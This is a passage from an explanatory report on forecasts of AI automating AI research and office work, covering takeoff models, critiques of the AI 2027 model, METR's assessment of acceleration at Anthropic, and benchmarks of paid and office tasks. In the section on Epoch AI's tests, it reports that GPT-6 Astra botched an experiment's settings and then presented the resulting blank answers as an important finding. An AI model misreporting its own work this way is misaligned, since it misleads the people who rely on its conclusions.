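|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, the process speeds up until it approaches a physical limit, while in the bottom row it slows down unless the company adds chips. With Lifland's values from December 2025, the condition for a taste-only singularity held in 38% of simulations. Progress was often quick in the others too, because the company kept adding chips. The median simulation took five years to get from an AC to superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

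Lifland personally expected that step to take about two years, and Kokotajlo about one and a half. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The August revision made very fast progress less likely because it takes into account that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. The earlier version assumed that better methods took effect immediately.

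TED-AI, the milestone closest to full cognitive automation, comes between the SAR and superintelligence. AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough". The model doesn't represent the work of accountants, lawyers or teachers separately, and assumes that AI gains their skills soon after it becomes skilled at AI research. That may be right, since an SAR could do extensive research into whatever AI still does badly. But if some skills can be learned only by spending years in an organisation, such as an accountant's sense of which suppliers send wrong invoices, the gap between SAR and TED-AI could be much longer than the model implies.

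### Older and simpler models

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 treated automation as a feedback loop before AI Futures Project did. It started with an estimate of the computation needed for AGI, based on the human brain, as in Cotra's biological anchors. It then divided research on software and hardware into many tasks. The main uncertainty was the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of those tasks and one that can do them all. The wider this gap, the longer AI takes to go from useful assistant to full replacement. A wide gap gives years of partial automation, during which AI is already helping to close it.

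With Davidson's own values, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that also models the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median values. Both models rely on comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation is needed, so they share the main weakness of Cotra's report.

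Kwa built his simpler model in about 15 hours because he found AI Futures Project's too complicated. He counted 33 parameters in theirs and used eight. He also left out time horizons, research taste and any assumption that AI will ever do all of AI research. His two equations are:

growth of S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, S is software efficiency and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. In the first equation, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so when AI does half the work, they can spend twice as long on each remaining task. In the second, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI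 becomes more capable.

Kwa's median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research is in 2032 (he gives both the middle and the end of the year). A rough calculation from his assumptions gives a similar date. He assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. Going from 37.5% to 99% with 1/v = 3, near the middle of his range, requires about 4.5 million times as much effective compute. He also assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that pace, the increase takes six years, which leads to the start of 2032. His simulations also include faster research and a slowdown in computing power after 2029, but they give nearly the same date, which suggests that the two effects roughly cancel out.

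The result depends heavily on v. Going from 50% to 99% takes 1,000 times as much effective compute at one end of Kwa's range and about 240 million times as much at the other. There is little data to narrow this range, and he couldn't test the model on the past because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. Still, he found that the median moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and ideas also quickly get harder to find. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it.

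By a wall, Kwa means that three things happen together: growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources. Limits on money and electricity make the slowdown fairly likely. But he points out that companies have already found several new uses for extra computing power, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

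Kwa's model makes 2032 look plausible without an intelligence explosion, but it offers little evidence about office work. Automation of AI research never reaches 100% in the model, so on his assumptions people would still be doing a small share of that research in 2035. By then, it would be producing 300 to 3,000 times as much as before.

### The criticism of the AI 2027 model

The current AI Futures Model replaced a cruder one that accompanied *AI 2027*. The earlier model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed the earlier model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and found problems with both its structure and its presentation.

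The most serious concerned the shape of a curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. They started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The time n doublings take never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whatever its starting value. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings and 37 months. Starting from one nanosecond, a horizon almost a trillion times shorter, would take 56 doublings but only 45 months, eight months longer. On an ordinary exponential with the same first doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add fifteen years.

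titotal accepted that such a curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted a good reason for choosing it, and thought the forecasters' reasons weak. One was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. Another argument, about how quickly companies release new models, actually pointed to slower progress, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

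METR's chart had only 11 points at the time, too few to settle which curve the trend followed. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to it, they matched the past almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. With a wider choice of curves and a pretext for dropping points that didn't fit, titotal could forecast superhuman coders in under a year, in ten years or never.

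The forecasters' preferred version of the model was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. titotal found that the code ignored this curve and used dates the forecasters had chosen. The forecasters had also widely shared a graph as the forecast's prediction, but it did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough idea, and later agreed that it did not represent the model's typical path.

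Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, corrected several of them and apologised for the graph, but they did not accept titotal's main conclusion. They argued that no model can include everything important about AI progress and also base each part on data, because the data for some parts doesn't exist yet. Leaving those parts out, they said, amounts to assuming that they have no influence. They also defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, and said that their model gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 even with no built-in acceleration in the horizon trend.

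*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique but argues that it sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. That objection is fair, because a forecast of something unprecedented can't rest on past data alone. But titotal also has a point, because a reader who sees simulations and fitted curves will expect the date to come from them, and this one came largely from the forecasters' judgment. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The model worked partly as a check on a date that its builders already found plausible, though Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in large part because of it.

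Later versions dealt with some of the criticism. A mid-2025 update treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved the medians to 2029 and 2030. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the original had, mostly because the forecasters expected less help from AI before that point. They said these improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. An upward-curving horizon remained an important part of the model until August 2026, when uplift became the main way of estimating when the AC would arrive.

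### Experiments, data and the slowest task

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, reject the idea that automating AI research would quickly lead to the automation of everything else. They argue that the need for experiments and data, and the way tasks depend on one another, would hold progress back.

In the past, AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If better algorithms came mainly from larger experiments, extra AI researchers would add little without extra chips. The AI Futures Model allows for this, but its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is wide, from 2 times to 201 times. If the true value is near the bottom of that range, Erdil and Besiroglu are largely right about coding, and an AC would make a useful but modest difference.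 If it is near the top, coding is a major obstacle, and removing it would transform AI research.

Tasks are complementary when being very good at one can't make up for being slow at another. Kwa assumes that this is strictly true of AI research, while AI Futures Project lets coding tasks substitute for one another slightly. If AI does its share of the tasks instantly and people concentrate on the rest, the two assumptions give these speed-ups:

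| Share of tasks that AI does | No substitution | Slight substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.8× |
| 90% | 10× | 32× |
| 99% | 100× | 1,000× |

On either assumption, most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. An AI that can do 90% of the work still leaves progress limited by people. At the furniture wholesaler, instant reconciliations would not close the books any sooner if the accountant still had to wait for the warehouse manager's invoices. The case for a long delay is strongest if the last tasks are also the hardest to automate. Kwa's S-shaped curve makes each further step towards 100% harder, but his median was still 2032, so complementary tasks alone don't push the date back by decades.

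The models handle data least well. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks that modeling data better would probably delay his dates a little, especially where AI can't rely entirely on data it generates itself. The need for outside data matters more for office work than for coding. To learn how an accountant handles a shipment dispute that lasts from November to March, an AI may need records of many such disputes or practice in real companies. The AI Futures Model doesn't account for the time needed to collect those records or get that practice.

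## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift than to any other measurement, but outsiders cannot measure it well. For most of 2026 they had to rely on what AI companies published about themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each of its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The technology site Tom's Hardware reports another internal figure, from a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025. By April 2026 an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had reached about 52 times the original speed.

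In a July research note, METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figure drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same result. If its code is twice as long, real output has only quadrupled, and the uplift in the first calculation falls from 2.8 to 2.

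Surveys of employees are not much more reliable. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on a survey of staff who used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published much better evidence on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

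METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists other complications that METR disclosed. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions.

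Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index:

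| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The 1.1 to 2.9 range comes from changing the analysis itself, such as the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. METR found that most of these alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what we can conclude from the index.

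METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the pooled comparison misleading. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before October 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison. Its models also now pass so much of many benchmarks that the scores are a weaker measure of further gains.

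Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace otherwise. METR was also able to include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. With these included, a one-time jump no longer fits the data well. Adding the latest internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

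METR says its conclusion rests on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

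A reader who trusts METR's judgment therefore has some reason to prefer "about twice" to the wide range that the index supports. But the hidden evidence probably doesn't settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also quite unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had reached a similar number by itself. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Whether the figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from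 mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure subjective and substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

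One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI systems doing research. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently because of reasoning models, which people invented. The public evidence can't rule out that people at Anthropic made a similar advance in 2025.

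Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Anthropic uses chips to test new ideas as well as to train its models. If AI made its researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, since otherwise they would spend their time waiting for results. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for this extra computing power, AI would explain less than half of the acceleration.

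It is hard to check whether Anthropic did this, because METR did not verify how the company divides up its chips. Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety work midway through the project. The answer matters for forecasts because AI labour can grow whenever a company builds a better model, while the number of chips a company can shift into experiments is limited by how many it has in other uses.

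### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

The first separates algorithms from computing power. Let s be the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and c the yearly growth in training compute, both in factors of ten. Effective compute used to grow by s + c. For it to grow twice as fast while c stays the same, algorithms have to supply the whole increase:

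new growth in algorithmic efficiency = 2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

That is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms contributed twice as much, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Epoch AI's industry-wide rates are fivefold annual growth in training compute and 2.8-fold in efficiency, which would give about 3.6.

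Next she asks how much extra research labour that takes. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double the rate of discovery. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

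Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, Anthropic could compensate for ideas getting harder to find by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. At two or three times the old speed, ideas get harder to find faster than the company can hire, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift to labour may need to be around 10 after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

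Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to every researcher thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast. A tenfold increase in staff would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought even a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely.

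The exponent of 0.5 carries most of the result. It stands for the importance of labour compared with experiments, and small changes in it make a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |

The labour required also depends on the size of the acceleration. If the true figure is 1.4, as in the analysis with all developers' models, and algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast as before. With Cotra's exponent, that takes about 3.2 times the labour.

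All of these figures assume that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, which Tadepalli doubts. If Anthropic increased labour and experiments by the same factor, doubling or tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take only two or three times the labour. That would still be an impressive gain, but it would not require researchers to do ten days' work in one.

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who report that AI makes them about 12 times as fast. Their figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the office messaging service, in which employees voted with emoji reactions. METR treats it as very loose evidence. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's method could have produced 3 times or 30 times with slightly different assumptions.

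People may also do a task much faster without getting proportionally more done, particularly if they use the time saved for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Reducing the Slack figure in the same proportion is a crude adjustment, but it would still give an uplift of roughly 6 to 8 times, far higher than any researchers have measured in an experiment.

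The inference also bears on the dispute over whether a shortage of chips will hold back AI research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest versions of the view that it will, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless experiments grow with it. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. His argument depends on labour having caused the doubling. If extra experiment compute caused much of it, Anthropic's experience is what proponents of that view would expect.

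### Experiments with random assignment

Self-reports and company-wide trends don't show what would have happened without AI, but experiments can for small tasks. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to be cautious about Slack polls that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

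The trial tested tools from early 2025 on code that its developers knew very well, so the slowdown is almost no evidence about the models of late 2026. METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were presumably the least willing to give it up, so the remaining sample would make AI look less useful than it was. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

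METR's latest experiment avoids the first of these problems by giving everyone an AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model extra training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

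The pilot compared two AI models, so it did not measure how much faster either one makes people than working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the gain took less than ten months. That fits with rapidly growing uplift, at least on work of this kind. Making code run faster suits AI unusually well, because each attempt can be timed within minutes. Researchers get no such feedback when they choose which idea to spend a month of the company's chips on.

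### Research that AI cannot yet do alone

Participants in METR's pilot worked with the AI, and at Anthropic AI also mainly helps people do research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

This finding is consistent with METR's estimate of a doubling, because people with good ideas can get much more done when AI carries them out. But it means the doubling is not yet evidence that AI could run the research without those people.

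*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't examine METR's reasons because the details of its work on bottlenecks are redacted.

### From AI research to other work

AI research is a tiny share of all cognitive work, but automating it could help automate the rest sooner, because automated researchers could work on whatever AI still does badly. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that soon after AI can do AI research, a company could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

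People who discuss this loop often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". According to METR (2026), some use the term for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Anthropic clearly meets the loose definition, but METR's assessment doesn't show that it meets a strict one. Observers also disagree about where the loop leads. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, some see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see only an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The acceleration that METR measured came after the workshop and makes the second view harder to hold.

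Even full automation of AI research would not by itself be full cognitive automation, because AI companies are unusually easy places for AI to work. Nearly everything their researchers do leaves a digital record, many of their experiments produce a numerical result, and the people who build the model can fix the problems they find in it. AI would have none of these advantages in doing the work of a furniture wholesaler's accountant. A model could double its score on well-specified tasks and still lack the local knowledge that job requires, such as the fact that the warehouse manager answers the phone but ignores email.

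How much automated research brings forward full cognitive automation depends on how much of the remaining work happens inside AI companies. Suppose full cognitive automation is six years away at the old pace. If automated research doubles the speed of all the remaining work, the wait falls to three years. But if two of the six years go into collecting records from ordinary workplaces and letting AI practise there, and this can neither go faster nor overlap with the rest, the wait falls only to four years. Even if AI companies worked ten times as fast as before, the wait would still be about two years and five months, most of it spent collecting the workplace records and letting AI practise.

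## Tests on paid and office work

Progress inside AI companies is a poor guide to when AI could take over jobs in other industries, so several research groups have tested AI on tasks that clients or employers pay people to do. Their results vary widely. In November 2026, one model did about 40% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a professional had, while no model could do a small research organisation's work to the standard it expects of its staff.

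### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, in 23 fields, that clients had paid freelancers to do. Each agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, such as an animation or a set of architectural drawings. Human graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

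| Model | Results published | Score | Equivalent out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Best agent in the first round | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. It can't do that again because the scale ends at 100%, so the odds of success are a fairer way to extend the trend. They rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 0.7:1, and another rise of that size would bring the score to 95% in late 2027. This is a rough guess from two data points, and about half of the gain in percentage points came with a single release.

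Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks this result is enough to show that the model can do tasks no AI could do before. He adds that the older Opus 5.5 still does slightly better on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two other tests in which a judge assesses finished work. So a model can double the score on one test of professional work without improving on another.

The index leaves out a large part of remote work because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require working in a team or dealing with the client along the way. It covers only work that somebody could separate from everything else, describe to a stranger and send off. The furniture wholesaler could hire a freelancer to build a cash-flow spreadsheet, which an AI might now do well, but it would not hire a freelancer to notice that a supplier's bank details had changed.

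A client using an AI that scores 41.3% would also need someone to find out which results are good, and for a set of architectural drawings that may take an architect. On the other hand, the highest realistic score is probably well below 100%, because a second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse than the first.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the results in October. The test used 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one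 attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch AI graded the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. If a model met all of them, Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that now lead Epoch AI's benchmark index. None met the employee standard.

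A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, but it set the limit on the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person who made this mistake might well notice it after seeing so many blank answers, but a reader who saw only Astra's conclusion could easily believe it.

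Another failure was a matter of taste. Epoch AI asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style. Fable 5.1 put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one. In general, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

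The test is harsh in that the AI has only a newcomer's knowledge of the organisation but must match an established employee. Unlike a real newcomer, it also can't ask questions or get comments on a draft. The test can also miss progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, models will keep failing the test even as AI does more of the work.

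In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried something similar with his own job. AI failed every task he gave it, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Nine months later, models do parts of such tasks well, but a person still has to find and fix the parts they get wrong.

### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

Eleven tasks from one organisation can't represent office work as a whole. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* summarises a much broader study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. Workers with expertise in those tasks gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI's answers.

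The lowest passing grade was "minimally sufficient", meaning that the answer was usable without edits. The higher grades were average and better than average. If the accountant asks for an email to a supplier about a missing invoice, a minimally sufficient one identifies the right invoice and makes the request clear, even if she would have written it better.

Across all the models in the study, between half and three quarters of the answers reached this grade. The success rate ranged from below 50% on legal tasks to over 70% on written tasks from installation and repair jobs. It fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks took people ten times as long.

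On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models improved from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Overall, Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the failure rate starts at F and halves every h years, then after t years it is:

failure rate = F × 2^(−t/h)

Starting from a 30% failure rate in the third quarter of 2025, the formula gives these dates:

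| Share of answers at least minimally sufficient | Halving every 2.2 years | Halving every 2.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2029 | 2030 |
| 95% | 2031 | 2032 |
| 99% | 2036 | 2039 |

The researchers themselves project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, and expect near-perfect performance to take several years longer. In a field where AI fails half the time, such as law, it would be a year and a half to two years behind the figures in the table if it improved at the same rate.

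These dates are hard to reconcile with full cognitive automation by 2030, since an employee whose work is unusable one time in ten still needs a supervisor. But the trend may be out of date, because the ratings end in the third quarter of 2025, before the models that raised the Remote Labor Index score from 2.5% to 41.3%. The odds of success rose about 1.6-fold in the five quarters the study covers, compared with 27-fold on the index in the following year. Different methods probably explain part of this gap, since the index tests agents that can use tools and revise their work, while Mertens and colleagues tested written answers.

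AI progress on ordinary office tasks may not have sped up as much as progress on the index. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that the same may not hold for tasks that are harder to check. Mertens and colleagues treat their projection as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

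They also gave the AI all the information it needed for each task. In a real office, that information may be incomplete or scattered across several systems, or regulations may restrict its use. Mertens therefore warns against treating the success rate as the share of tasks that employers could or should automate today.

### Judgment when feedback is slow

Some decisions are hard to grade. If an accountant lets a struggling customer pay late, she may not learn for a year whether that was wise, and even then she won't know what would have happened if she had refused. Companies find it difficult to train models for such decisions because reinforcement learning needs a result to reward.

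METR included some tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged whether the tests would be useful. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none useful. However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for METR to adopt.

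In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task resembles Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5's conceptual reasoning. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on such hard-to-check tasks, so these tasks can't yet be used to forecast a date as time horizons can.

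*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. In each question, the model must choose which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

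With only 92 pairs, chance alone can move a score by about ten percentage points in either direction, so Fable 5 may have been doing little better than guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which newer models scored near or below chance. The sample is too small to show that models have become worse, but the scores show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in coding.

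One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web. A more basic problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has run all the proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgment than the experts would therefore lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

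The same weakness appears when models carry out research themselves. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, though, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

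Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but METR (2026) thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though METR was not certain.

### Getting it right every time

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says these gaps no longer come from simple errors. Researchers who look for simple errors can still find them, though his description may fit how the model feels in everyday use.

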